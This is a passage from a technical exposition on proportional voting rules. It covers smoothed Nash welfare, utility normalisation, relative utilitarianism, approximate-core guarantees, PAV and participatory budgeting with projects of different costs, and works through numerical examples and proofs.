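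A smaller offset reduces the problem. When utilities are scaled so that all items together are worth 1, each group gets one item if the offset is below 1/8. As the offset goes to zero, the different scalings come to lead to the same choice whenever some feasible set gives every voter something, because rescaling a voter's utilities doesn't change which set maximizes the plain product.

### The best feasible set

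We can also divide each voter's utilities by the value of that voter's best feasible set. A voter's total utility is then a fraction of the most he or she could get. Rey and Maly call this relative satisfaction and trace it to work by Lackner, Maly and Rey. Items that no feasible set contains don't affect this fraction, and every voter's proportional share becomes 1/n. When items differ in cost, finding each voter's best set is a knapsack problem, which is hard in theory but usually manageable in practice.

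However, this scaling has a serious fault when combined with an added one. Utility sums lie between 0 and 1, so the factors lie between 1 and 2. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over that range, with a slope that falls only from 1 to 1/2. A small gain for a voter with nothing therefore counts at most twice as much as the same gain for a voter who already has nearly everything.

Suppose two groups of voters with no liked items in common fill k places, and every voter likes at least k items equally. Each liked item is worth 1/k, so adding one to each voter's utility is like giving every voter k imaginary items they like. The last item for the larger group adds ln(2k/(2k − 1)) per member, and the first item for the smaller group adds ln((k + 1)/k) per member. The second number is always less than twice the first, so a group at least twice as large as the other takes every place, whatever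 k is. For example, if there are 100 places, a group of 67 voters takes all of them and leaves the other 33 voters with no items they like.

When five items are to be chosen, 64 voters against 36 are enough to win all five, although the proportional share of the 36 is 1.8 items. Scaling utilities so that each voter's favourite item is worth 1 would give the smaller group one item even if it had only 30 of the 100 voters.

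Scaling each voter's utilities so that all items together sum to 1 has the same fault, because the voter's total utility again cannot exceed 1. A voter who likes many more than k items then starts with even more imaginary items.

Adding 1/k instead of one makes the added amount worth one item to a voter who likes k or more items. But if a voter likes only one item, that item makes up the whole value of her best set, so the added amount is worth only a fraction of it. With five places, the added amount is 0.2. Her first item then adds ln 6, or 1.79, while a first item adds ln 2, or 0.69, for a voter who likes five items equally. The rule would therefore give voters who like only one item about 2.6 times as much weight when deciding who gets a first item. Setting each voter's favourite item to 1 avoids this, because the added amount is then the same relative to the favourite item for both kinds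 of voter.

### Relative utilitarianism

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, adding one to each and summing the logarithms is close to summing the utilities themselves. Economists have studied sums of normalised utilities for decades. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each person's utilities so that the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, then rank outcomes by the sum. If the worst outcome is that the group chooses nothing, this equals the sum of the fractions from the previous section.

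Dhillon and Mertens derive the rule from weaker versions of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for collective rankings. Under one of Arrow's conditions, society's ranking of two outcomes may depend only on how people rank those two. Their version mainly removes the ban on considering how strongly people prefer one outcome to the other. Measuring this strength requires comparing both outcomes with something else, such as a person's best and worst outcomes.

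Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule in a way that makes its main assumption easier to see. They start from John Harsanyi's theorem that, roughly, if individuals and society all choose rationally between gambles, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

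To find them, Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference by probabilities. Suppose a person finds one outcome as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and finds another as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best, again with the worst otherwise. The strength of the preference between the two is the difference, 0.4. Karni and Weymark require society to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everybody else is indifferent. One person's gain of 0.4 must then cancel the other's loss of 0.4, which is possible only if the two have equal weights.

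The requirement assumes that everyone gains equally in going from their worst outcome to their best. Karni and Weymark accept that this is an ethical judgment. It treats people as equally capable of well-being whether or not they are. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, start instead from a planner's choices and infer the rate at which the planner would trade a chance of one person's favourite outcome for a chance of another's.

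Smoothed Nash welfare involves similar comparisons between voters. With raw scores, one point is an equal gain for every voter who has nothing. With the favourite item set to 1, getting a favourite item is an equal gain for these voters. With the other two scalings, the equal gain is getting the best feasible set or getting every item on the list. An organiser who adds a constant accepts one of these comparisons, and should be willing to defend it both to a voter who barely cares about the result and to one who cares a great deal.

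Aziz points out that some results about normalised sums imply a guarantee that doesn't depend on such comparisons. For example, if an outcome achieves at least 90 per cent of the largest normalised sum, no other outcome would be a Pareto improvement even if it gave everyone a tenth less utility. This holds however we rescale anyone's utilities. Because each voter's factor grows with that voter's utility, the set with the largest smoothed product is also Pareto optimal under every scaling, though Pareto optimality is a weak test of fairness.

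Arrow disliked the normalised sum because irrelevant options can change it. Suppose two residents prefer a park to a library and a third prefers the library. With each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, the park has a sum of 2 and the library has a sum of 1. Then a landfill is added to the options. The first two residents dislike it so much that it becomes the 0 on their scales, and the library rises to 0.9 while the park stays at 1. The third resident dislikes the landfill exactly as much as the park, so both are at 0. The park's sum is still 2, but the library's is now 2.8, so the library wins even though nobody prefers the added landfill to the park.

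In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. They propose measuring each person's range only over Pareto optimal outcomes and lotteries. This excludes the landfill, so the park wins again.

When the zero for shared items is the outcome in which the group chooses none of them, a dominated set can't distort the scale in this way. Any set that dominates it gives every voter at least as much, so it is never the only best set for any voter. But the remedy does not help with the stadium that costs the whole budget. No other set is better for the Y voters, so the stadium is Pareto optimal and remains part of their range.

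### What voters can gain by changing their scores

With raw scores, voters can gain by writing larger numbers. In the election with 80, 10 and 10 voters, suppose everyone starts with a score of 1 for each liked item. If the ten Y voters write 9 instead, their first item adds 10 × ln 10, or 23.03, slightly more than the 23.01 that the third X item adds, so they get an item. If the Y and Z voters all write 25, each group gets one.

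The X voters can respond by raising their own scores, but however high they go, their second item never adds more than 80 × ln 2, or about 55.5. A small group that writes 256 exceeds that. If everybody exaggerates without limit, the added one becomes negligible and the outcome is the same as under the plain product, with one item for each group.

With normalisation, a voter gains nothing by multiplying all their scores by the same number, but they can still change some scores relative to others. If each voter's favourite item is scaled to 1, the Y voters who want a stadium do better to leave it off their ballots when they have no chance of getting it. The same is true if each voter's best feasible set is scaled to 1, provided that the stadium is feasible.

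When each voter's scores add up to 1, voters can gain by concentrating their scores on one item. In the example with broad and narrow tastes, the fifty broad voters could agree to give their full score of 1 to the same one of their ten items. That item would then add 50 × ln 2, or 34.7, compared with 14.4 for the narrow group's second item, so each group would get one item. But if the broad voters concentrated their scores without agreeing on an item, and five of them backed each of the ten, each item would add only 3.5, less than the 4.8 it adds with honest scores. This scaling therefore favours people who can coordinate, such as the members of a sports club.

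Fain and colleagues set manipulation aside for two reasons. First, even when items go to individual owners, rules that are efficient and immune to manipulation can be dictatorial. Second, a single voter usually has little influence in a large electorate. The second reason holds for voters who act alone, but ten voters out of a hundred were enough in the example above, and a club can reach that share in a local vote with low turnout.

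In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who divide goods among themselves by the normalised sum and may report whatever utilities they like, within some limits. One possible equilibrium is the division that a market with equal incomes would produce from their true utilities, subject to certain constraints. So strategic reports need not lead to an unfair result. This is only partly reassuring for shared items, because a person can benefit from what others vote for.

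### A sensitivity test

Since no scaling is free of faults, it is worth checking how much the outcome depends on it. For a short list of items, a spreadsheet is enough. Give each feasible set a row, and calculate

ln(ℓD₁ + u₁(c)) + ln(ℓD₂ + u₂(c)) + ... + ln(ℓDₙ + uₙ(c))

from the raw scores. For a given scaling, the set with the largest total wins. When there are too many sets to list, one can start from the current winner and check whether any exchange of items that the rules allow gives a higher total. This may miss a better set that is several exchanges away, but it often reveals a fragile result.

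1. Remove items that belong to no feasible set, and then voters who like none of the remaining items.
2. Find the winner with Dᵢ equal to the value of the favourite item, the best feasible set and all items together, using offsets of 0.1 and 1 for each.
3. If raw scores are an option, multiply everyone's scores by 10 and by 100 and see whether the winner changes.
4. Take out a few losing items, especially expensive favourites and near-copies of other proposals, and recalculate the scales. The winner should stay the same.

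The table below shows the results of applying the second step to the three elections in this section. For the first two, we assume that each voter likes exactly as many items as there are places.

| Election | Offset | Favourite item | Best feasible set | All items together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 voters, five places | 0.1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| | 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 80, 10 and 10 voters, three places | 0.1 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
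| | 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 50 broad and 50 narrow voters, two places | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

With 80, 10 and 10 voters, the result is the same throughout, so the organisers can defend it without choosing a scale, as long as they normalise. With 80 and 20 voters, whether the minority gets its item depends on the offset, but the scaling makes no difference at these two offsets. In the last election, the broad group goes without an item only when a large offset is combined with a fixed total for all items, which is a good reason to avoid that combination.

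If the runs disagree, the items that win in all of them are a safe start, and the organisers can tell voters which items' selection depends on the scale. The organisers should still fix the scaling and the offset before seeing any ballots, because in an election like the one with 80 and 20 voters, whoever chooses them afterwards decides who gets the last item.

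## Fairness guarantees when items cost the same

Fluschnik and colleagues claim in a footnote that adding one makes outcomes fairer, provided that utilities are normalised. They rely on a theorem by Fain and colleagues, which holds for committees, issue-by-issue decisions and any other matroid, where we can swap items one at a time. The theorem does not extend to items with different costs, which are the main subject of Fluschnik and colleagues' paper.

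Suppose that each voter's favourite item is worth 1, and let c be the feasible set that maximises ln(1 + u₁(c)) + ... + ln(1 + uₙ(c)). Fain and colleagues proved that c is in the approximate core with an additive slack of 2 and no multiplicative slack. This means that no group S of voters has a feasible set d for which (|S|/n) · uᵢ(d) is at least uᵢ(c) + 2 for every member i and strictly greater for at least one.

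### What a slack of two items allows

The guarantee is simplest when all members of a group have the same utilities. If the group's best feasible set, scaled down to its share of the population, is worth q favourite items, each member gets at least q − 2. For example, a group entitled to ten items gets at least eight. In the example with 80 and 20 voters, the 20 Y voters are entitled to one item, so the theorem allows them to get none.

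In a committee of five, the theorem guarantees nothing to a united group with at most 40 per cent of the voters. In a committee of 50, the limit is 4 per cent. A divided group has less protection than a united one, because the theorem only rules out alternatives that would give every member the required gain. In a large electorate, the guarantee is nearly worthless to a single voter. Garg and colleagues point out that even a slack of 1 would protect individuals less than proportionality up to one item does.

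The footnote is right about large groups, though. In the earlier example with specialists and generalists, the plain product needed a slack of 4 with ten issues and 49 with a hundred. With normalised utilities and an added one, the slack never exceeds 2 for any number of issues.

### Why no group can object by more

The proof resembles the one for divisible budgets, but compares c with d by swapping whole items. It pairs each item j in c with an item j′ in d so that replacing j with j′ leaves a feasible set. An item in both sets is paired with itself.

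Begin with the removals. Take each item out of c in turn, putting it back before removing the next. Removing item j, which is worth uᵢⱼ to voter i, lowers that voter's logarithm by at most

uᵢⱼ / (1 + uᵢ(c) − uᵢⱼ) ≤ uᵢⱼ / uᵢ(c).

The inequality holds because no item is worth more than 1. Summed over all the items in c, the right-hand side is uᵢ(c)/uᵢ(c) = 1, so voter i loses at most 1 across all the removals. A voter who gets zero utility from c loses nothing. The n voters therefore lose at most n in total.

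Now add the partner j′ after each removal. Voter i's logarithm rises by at least

uᵢⱼ′ / (1 + uᵢ(c) − uᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ′) ≥ uᵢⱼ′ / (uᵢ(c) + 2),

again because no item is worth more than 1. Over all the partners, this adds up to at least uᵢ(d)/(uᵢ(c) + 2).

If a group S had an objection with a slack of 2, this ratio would be at least n/|S| for each member and higher for at least one, so the members' ratios would add up to more than n. The additions would then gain more than n in total, while the removals would lose at most n. At least one swap would therefore gain more than it loses, which is impossible because c already has the largest sum of logarithms.

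Without an objection of this size, such a swap may not exist. In the example with 80 and 20 voters, every swap of an X item for a Y item slightly lowers Nash welfare, so five X items remain the best choice.

### What the normalisation does

Both inequalities use the fact that no item is worth more than 1 to any voter. This also holds if we scale utilities so that the best feasible set, or all items together, is worth 1, so the proof still works. But the theorem is then trivially true, because no voter's total utility can exceed 1 and so no alternative can beat the outcome by 2. The theorem is informative only when each voter's favourite item is worth 1, and a claim about "normalised" utilities should specify that scaling. In the model of Fluschnik and colleagues, where utilities are whole numbers, that scaling allows only utilities of 0 and 1, as on an approval ballot.

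With raw scores, the added one may be too large or too small. If a favourite item is worth only 0.1, adding one amounts to an offset of 10 favourite items. For any offset ℓ of at least 1, the second denominator in the proof becomes uᵢ(c) + ℓ + 1, so the same proof gives a slack of 11 favourite items. If voters give the maximum score of 10 to everything they like, adding one amounts to an offset of only 0.1 favourite items, and the first inequality fails.

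This failure can be severe. Suppose a library buys 9,900 books for 10,000 readers. A hundred readers like all 10,000 crime novels on the list and nothing else, and each of the other 9,900 wants one particular book that nobody else wants. The crime readers are entitled to 99 books.

| Offset, with a liked book worth 1 | Crime novels chosen |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 91 |
| 1 | 143 |

With an offset of 0.5, a lone reader's book adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the sum of logarithms. The crime readers' next book adds about 100 divided by the number they already have, so they get only about 100/1.10 books, which is 8 too few. In a library with ten times as many readers of each type and ten times as many places, they would be 80 short, so no fixed slack covers the shortfall in libraries of every size.

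The same happens whenever a first item adds more than 1, which is true for every offset below 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58. Justified representation holds for all approval ballots only if the offset is no larger than this same value. Lowering the offset from 1 to one half therefore protects groups entitled to a single item but gives up the fixed slack for groups entitled to many.

### Finding such a set

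Maximising the sum of logarithms exactly is NP-hard, as Fluschnik and colleagues show. Fortunately, the proof only uses the fact that no single swap improves on c, so a set that is best among its immediate neighbours will do. Fain and colleagues turn this into a local search:

1. Start with any feasible set.
2. Look for a swap that raises the sum of logarithms by at least nε/(4m²), where m is the number of items on the list and ε is a small number chosen in advance.
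3. Make the swap and repeat, stopping when no such swap is left.

The result is in the approximate core with a slack of 2 + ε. The search makes at most 4m² × ln(1 + m)/ε swaps, because the sum of logarithms can't exceed n × ln(1 + m). With 50 items and ε = 0.1, that is fewer than 400,000 swaps, however many people vote.

The minimum improvement matters in theory. Becker and colleagues cite an example in which a similar search for PAV, without this minimum, makes more swaps than any polynomial in the size of the election. Unlike the true optimum, a set that no single swap improves may not be Pareto optimal, because exchanging two items at once might benefit everybody.

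### Closing the gap between one and two

Fain and colleagues also show that no rule can guarantee a slack below 1. Take ten voters and thirteen issues. Eight of the issues have one option for each voter, which pleases only that voter. The other five have one option for each pair of voters, which pleases only that pair. A voter gets utility 1 from each chosen option that pleases them.

Any outcome produces 8 + 10 = 18 units of utility, too few to give all ten voters 2 each. So either at least two voters have 1 or less, or one voter has nothing and the other nine have exactly 2 each. In the first case, two voters with 1 or less could propose to win all five pair issues together and four single issues each. This would give each of them 9, which scales down to 1.8, at least 0.8 more than they have. In the second case, the voter with nothing could claim all thirteen issues, for a utility of 13,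 which scales down to 1.3. With n voters, n − 2 single issues and n/2 pair issues, the required slack is at least 1 − 2/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

When each item goes to one owner, adding one to each person's utility achieves a slack of 1, the best possible. To prove this, Fain and colleagues set the price of each item to its value for its owner divided by the owner's utility sum. The prices of one owner's items then add up to 1, and all prices add up to at most n. Since moving an item to another person cannot raise the smoothed product, its value to that person, divided by one plus that person's utility sum, is at most its price. An objection with a slack of 1 would need these fractions to add up to more than n, but they add up to at most n. The bound is tighter than for shared items because a person who receives an item doesn't have to give one up.

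For shared items, Fain and colleagues left open whether a slack of 1 is always possible, and Garg and colleagues still cited the figure of 2 three years later. But the swap proof can be tightened to give a slack of 1.5 for the same rule. The logarithm flattens as it rises, so an item worth a fraction h of a favourite adds at least h times what a favourite would. For a voter with utility sum u, a favourite adds at least ln((u + 2)/(u + 1)), which is always more than 1/(u + 1.5). The proof therefore still works with u + 1.5 in place of u + 2. The rule can't guarantee a slack much below 1.5, since a minority entitled to 1.4 items can get none.

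Replacing the logarithm removes the rest of the gap. Let H be the function that extends the harmonic numbers of PAV to fractions, which Celine and colleagues use for goods with owners. It also flattens as it rises, and for every x above zero it satisfies

H(x) − H(x − 1) = 1/x.

Keep each voter's favourite item at 1, and choose the feasible set c with the largest value of H(u₁(c)) + ... + H(uₙ(c)). Removing an item worth h from a voter with utility sum u costs at most h times as much as removing a whole unit, or h/u. (If u is below 1, the comparison uses values of H between −1 and 0, where the formula still works.) The removals therefore cost at most n in total, as before. Adding an item worth h gains at least h times as much as adding a whole unit, or h/(u + 1). The additions therefore gain at least

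u₁(d)/(u₁(c) + 1) + u₂(d)/(u₂(c) + 1) + ... + uₙ(d)/(uₙ(c) + 1).

If a group objected with a slack of 1, this sum would be more than n, and some swap would improve on c. So a slack of 1 is always possible under matroid constraints, and the examples with single and pair issues show that no lower slack is always possible. With approval ballots, the rule is PAV.

With approval ballots, a logarithm with an offset of exactly 1/(e − 1) comes close to PAV's guarantees. The score losses from removing each chosen item still sum to at most n, the slack is about 1.08, and justified representation holds. No other offset gives both a fixed slack and justified representation, though PAV gives both without one.

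### Pairs and exclusions

The guarantees are weaker when one new item can force out several old ones. Suppose teachers vote on which older pupils to pair with which younger ones, and no pupil may be in two pairs. Such a set of pairs is called a matching. Forming a new pair may break up two existing ones, so single swaps are no longer enough.

Fain and colleagues let the local search add up to 2/δ new pairs at once, where δ is the multiplicative slack, and remove any pairs that conflict with them. They also raise the offset to about 1 + 4/δ, so that removing several pairs together can't lower a voter's term in the objective too much. The outcome then has an additive slack of 8 + 6/δ. With δ = 1, the offset is 5, and a group can object only if its scaled alternative gives every member at least twice their current utility plus 14. This guarantee might matter when there are hundreds of pairs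 to form, but hardly for one class of thirty.

Some additive slack is unavoidable here as well. There are two ways to pair two older pupils with two younger ones. If one teacher values only the pairs in one arrangement and a second teacher values only those in the other, at least one of them gets nothing, despite having a scaled claim to half of two pairs. Additive slack below 1 doesn't cover that claim, and multiplicative slack doesn't help a teacher whose utility is zero.

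If some items exclude others, even a guarantee with a large slack may be impossible to meet. Suppose two voters like ten items each, and choosing any item one voter likes rules out every item the other likes. One voter then gets nothing despite a claim to five items, and this claim grows without limit as the number of items each voter likes increases. *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) therefore uses a different definition of the core, for which the approximation factor depends on the voters' utilities but not on the constraints. For approval ballots under a matroid, the same local search gives an approximate core under either definition.

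### Committees and the scaled budget

Most later work on committees concerns the other version of the core, in which a group's budget shrinks but its utilities don't. Until 2026, researchers could only approximate this version in general. As Becker and colleagues recount, one line of work let a group object only if it was larger, by some factor, than its proposal required. For approval ballots, the necessary factor fell from 16 to 3.65 and then to 2. Other researchers proved exact results for small elections. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) covered elections with at most seven different ballots, and Goel and colleagues covered those with at most eight voters.

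Goel and colleagues add weights to Nash welfare. In the earlier example with three voters and 18 places, maximizing the plain product gave each voter a utility of 8, and voters 1 and 2 could object. Because those two voters share six items, 8 of the remaining 12 places went to items for voter 3. If the shared items count only half in the voters' utilities, the committee with the largest product has three further items for each of voters 1 and 2 and six for voter 3. Voters 1 and 2 then have 9 items each and can no longer object. When committees may contain fractions of items, weights that prevent such objections exist under a mild condition on the ballots. For whole items, Goel and colleagues could only conjecture that a similar weighting always works.

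PAV has the same weakness. Becker and colleagues give an example with four voters and eight places. Anna and Ben both approve items 1 and 2, Anna also approves item 3, and Ben also approves item 4. The other two voters both approve items 5 to 10. One of the committees with the highest PAV score consists of items 1, 2 and 5 to 10, which gives Anna and Ben only two approved items each. They are half of the electorate, so their proportional share is four places, and filling those places with items 1 to 4 would give each of them three approved items.

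The proof that a core committee always exists turns the voters' dollars into a test. With one dollar per voter, a place in this example costs 50 cents. Voters may pay only for chosen items that they approve, and they keep some money in reserve. Becker and colleagues look for payments that meet three conditions:

- No voter pays more for an item than they keep in reserve.
- No chosen item receives more than its price.
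- The voters who approve a rejected item have less than its price in reserve between them.

If such payments exist, no group can object. Suppose a proposal gives every member of a group at least one more approved item than before. Let each member pay their old contribution for every approved item the proposal keeps, and their whole reserve for every approved item it adds. Each member gains more approved items than they lose, and no old payment was larger than the reserve, so each member pays at least a dollar. But the kept items receive at most their price and the added items receive less than theirs, so the proposal costs more than the group has.

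The PAV committee in the example fails the test. Anna and Ben may pay at most a dollar between them for items 1 and 2, so at least one of them has 50 cents left, enough for item 3 or item 4. Replacing item 10 with item 3 gives a committee that passes the test and has the same PAV score. Anna can pay 20 cents each for items 1 and 2 and 30 cents for item 3, which leaves her 30 cents. Ben can pay 30 cents each for items 1 and 2, which leaves him 40 cents.

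To find a committee that always passes, Becker and colleagues choose the committee and the payments together. Their rule maximises a total score that is higher when each voter's dollar is spread more evenly over approved items and the reserve. When the spread is perfectly even, a voter's score is the harmonic number that PAV would give. The proof again uses a swap. If the supporters of a rejected item held its full price in reserve, adding the item would raise the total score by at least n/k. Some item could then be removed, lowering the total by at most n/(k + 1), so the swap would raise the score.

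A local search finds such a committee in polynomial time, and the proof checker Lean has verified the existence theorem. The payments even rule out objections in which a group proposes fractions of items. For example, a group with a tenth of the voters could propose a tenth of every item in some full committee, which would give each member a tenth of that committee's utility, just as in the core with scaled utilities. The committee found by the search therefore also has a slack of 1 in that core, so a group that uses approval ballots need not choose between the two versions of the core.

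With finer utilities, the scaled-budget core can be empty. The best guarantee Fain and colleagues could give for committees in this case has a small multiplicative slack and an additive slack that grows with the logarithm of the number of places.

### The harm ratio

The core compares a group with the whole electorate, including people with no stake in the dispute. *Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) proposes a test that counts only those who would lose. This restores part of the idea of envy for shared outcomes, because one person can point to another as the reason they are badly served.

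In its group form, the test considers a group S that would prefer an alternative d to the outcome c, and a group T that may lose from the change. Everyone outside both groups must get at least as much from d as from c. The outcome has a group harm ratio of α if no such groups and alternative satisfy

(|S|/|S ∪ T|) · uᵢ(d) ≥ α · uᵢ(c) for every voter i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. A ratio of 1 is the ideal. If T includes everybody outside S, the condition is the one for the core with scaled utilities, so any outcome with a ratio of 1 is in that core.

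Suppose two clubs with ten members each compete for ten evenings in a town hall, and the other 980 residents already have everything they want. One club gets eight evenings and the other gets two. The smaller allocation does not violate the core, because ten people in a thousand are entitled to only 0.1 evenings. But the disadvantaged club makes up half of the people involved, so its share would be five evenings, and the harm ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. Maximising the product gives each club five evenings and lowers the ratio to 1.

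Ebadian and colleagues prove that, for divisible outcomes, the Nash outcome, which maximises the product of utilities, has a group harm ratio of 1. This holds when the set of possible utilities is closed and bounded and, for any mixture of two outcomes, either the mixture itself or something at least as good for everybody is available. Conversely, any outcome with a ratio of 1 has a geometric mean of utilities at least half the maximum.

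For whole items, the ratio has the same difficulty with zeros as the plain product. It is infinite whenever a voter has nothing but could have had something, even if helping that voter would hurt everyone else. In the example with ten specialists and ten generalists, only the outcome with A on every issue has a finite ratio, which is 5. The harm ratio therefore agrees with the plain product there and conflicts with both the added one and the core. Anyone who thinks the plain product does too much for lone voters will object to this test for the same reason.

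Ebadian and colleagues avoid infinite values in their experiments by counting a utility of zero as a small positive number and by measuring how the ratio changes when only larger groups may complain. They studied 321 participatory budgeting elections from five Polish cities, each with fewer than 15 projects. The product gave the lowest ratios, and PAV and the product with one added did about as well. Maximising the sum of utilities was close behind, ahead of two rules known for treating minorities well, because it gave most voters more utility than they did. In these elections, a low harm ratio at least partly reflected high overall utility, so it is weak evidence that the product treats minorities fairly.

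## Choosing projects with different costs

When items have different costs, the guarantees based on swaps no longer apply, but maximizing the product with one added still divides the budget well in one example from Fluschnik and colleagues. The earlier groups of 300, 200 and 100 voters each want their own kind of item, and these items cost 3, 2 and 1. With a budget of 6, maximizing the product with one added selects one item for each group. Each group's share of the money then equals its share of the voters: a half, a third and a sixth.

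The prices in this example happen to be proportional to the sizes of the groups, so the first item for each group adds the same amount per unit of money, 69.3, to the sum of logarithms. With other prices, the rule does not guarantee each group a share of the money proportional to its size.

### A voter who gets 100 projects instead of 13,000

For every offset, Fain and colleagues constructed an election in which smoothed Nash welfare is far from the core. One version has 7,600 voters and a budget of 100 million. There are 100 large projects, which cost a million each and are worth 1 each to every voter, and 100 million small projects, which cost 1 each. Only one voter values the small projects, at 1 each.

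The rule spends the whole budget on large projects, so everybody gets a utility of 100. But the one voter's share of the budget is about 13,000, enough to buy 13,000 small projects. In either version of the core, an additive slack of 2 is far too small to rule out her objection.

Giving up a single large project would pay for a million small ones and take away a hundredth of the other voters' utility. With an offset of 1, the exchange raises the one voter's logarithm by only about 9.2, from ln 101 to about ln 1,000,000. The other 7,599 voters lose ln(101/100) each, or about 76 in total, so the rule keeps the large project. Any offset up to 100 fails in the same way, and so does a larger offset when the budget is large enough.

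Part of the problem is the size of the exchange. If large projects were divisible, the group could move one unit of money from them to a small project. The one voter's gain, measured in logarithms, would then be about 130 times the total loss to the others. When whole items have equal costs, a swap can give a voter at most one more favourite item, and the logarithm is fairly close to a straight line over that small a change, whereas over a million items it is almost flat.

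The rule also ignores how much is spent per unit of utility, because costs only determine which sets of projects are feasible. A large project and a small one each give the one voter a utility of 1, although the large one costs a million times as much.

For budgets, Fain and colleagues therefore use another algorithm, which treats the projects as divisible and then randomly rounds the result to whole projects. It guarantees an approximate core with a small multiplicative slack if no project takes up much of the budget. The additive slack grows at most about as fast as the logarithm of the number of projects, and stays close to a constant if all the projects together cost only a few times the budget.

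The constants are large, though. In a similar proof for committees, when the multiplicative slack is 100 per cent, the additive slack is larger than the whole committee unless the committee has more than about 15,000 places.

### Two towns with the same ballots

In *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) show that adjusting the formula cannot make up for leaving out the projects' costs. They imagine two towns, each with 90,000 residents and a budget of $90,000. In both, the 60,000 residents of Leftside approve three projects, and the 30,000 residents of Rightside approve a fourth.

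In Twotown, every project costs $30,000. Leftside's share of the budget pays for two projects and Rightside's pays for one, so the proportional choice is two Leftside projects and the Rightside project. In Onetown, each Leftside project costs $20,000, and the Rightside project costs more than $30,000 but no more than $50,000. Leftside's share pays for all three of its projects, but Rightside's share is too small to pay for its project.

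Both towns have the same ballots and the same largest feasible sets, which are either all three Leftside projects or two of them and the Rightside project. A rule that uses only utilities and feasible sets must therefore make the same choice in both towns, and in one of them that choice will not match the groups' shares of the money. PAV, the plain product and the product with one added all fund the Rightside project in both towns.

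A related limit applies even when all items cost the same. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* calls a rule welfarist if it maximises some function of the voters' utilities, as all versions of Nash welfare do. The paper compares two elections in which eight voters choose 20 items by approval. In both, the first four voters and the last four approve no items in common, so each half should fill ten places.

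In the first election, giving each half of the voters ten places gives every voter 6 approved items. In the second, the first four voters agree on more items and the last four agree on fewer, so the same split gives the first four 7 items each and the last four 5. Both patterns of utility are possible in both elections. A welfarist rule must rank the two patterns the same way in both, so it cannot give each half ten places in both. The product of utilities is higher when every voter has 6, and maximizing it in the second election gives 14 of the 20 places to the last four voters. The paper also proves that no welfarist rule always selects a committee in the scaled-budget core.

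One could reply that 6 for everybody is fairer. The first four voters are easier to please because they agree with each other, and it is not obvious that they should benefit from this. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* describes this as a disagreement between a fair distribution of welfare and a fair distribution of power. PAV favours equal welfare, but within a limit. When costs are equal, no group could use its share of the places to give every member more than twice as many approved items as PAV does. The paper proves that no rule can improve on this factor of two if it always prefers a more equal division of the same total between two voters.

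PAV loses this protection when projects have different costs. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, the 2021 version of a paper by Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, gives an example that works as follows for 100 voters and a budget of $100,000. Ninety-nine voters approve ten projects that cost $10,000 each, and the last voter approves ten benches that cost $100 each. Her share of the budget, $1,000, would pay for all ten benches, but PAV and the product with one added both spend everything on the other projects and leave her with nothing. Dropping one large project would lower the logarithm of that product by 9.4, while funding the ten benches would raise it by only 2.4. Equal welfare can't justify this result, because 99 voters have ten projects each and the last has none.

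### Giving each group its share of the money

The scaled-budget core extends directly to projects with different costs. A group S has an objection to the chosen set if every member of S strictly prefers another set of projects that costs at most |S|/n of the budget. In the bench example, a single voter is enough for an objection.

The scaled-budget core and the scaled-utility core can give opposite results. If Onetown funds two Leftside projects and the Rightside project, Leftside can object under the scaled-budget core, because its $60,000 would buy three projects. It cannot object under the scaled-utility core, because two thirds of three projects is two, which it already has. If the town instead funds three Leftside projects, Rightside cannot object under the scaled-budget core, because it cannot afford its project. It can object under the scaled-utility core, because a third of a project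 is more than the nothing it has now.

So Onetown counts against the product only for people who think that each group should control its share of the money. Funding three Leftside projects gives a third of the residents nothing and leaves $30,000 unspent, and many residents would probably prefer the other choice. The argument for letting each group control its share is stronger when the Rightside project costs $50,000, because a third of the residents would then receive five ninths of the budget.

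As with committees, the scaled-budget core can be empty when utilities can take values other than 0 and 1. In an example from Fain and colleagues, three projects cost 2 each and the budget is 3, so only one can be funded.

| | Project a | Project b | Project c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Voter 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the group funds a, voters 2 and 3 can object that they both prefer c and that their two thirds of the budget is enough to pay for it. If the group funds b or c instead, another pair can make the same kind of objection.

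Approval ballots do not remove the problem. Becker and colleagues' proof that a core committee always exists assumes equal costs, and Maly shows that the core can be empty when costs differ. In *A Tight Bound on the Approximate Core for Participatory Budgeting*, Langevin (2026) shows that for three voters the core can always be approximated within a factor of 7/6, and that no smaller factor always works. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) gives a factor of 6.24 for any number of voters, with general preferences and costs. It replaces utilities with rankings, so there are no units to choose, but a factor this large allows a good deal of unfairness.

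The product does much better when projects can be partly funded. Aziz and colleagues report that the allocation with the largest product then satisfies a condition called average fair share. Each voter's utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to projects they approve. If a group S of the n voters approves a common project, the average utility of its members must be at least |S|/n.

This follows from the ratio inequality for divisible budgets. Spending everything on the common project would give each member a utility of 1. When the outcome c with the largest product is compared with that outcome, the inequality implies that the members' values of 1/uᵢ(c) add up to at most n. Their average is then at most n/|S|, so the average of uᵢ(c) is at least the reciprocal, |S|/n.

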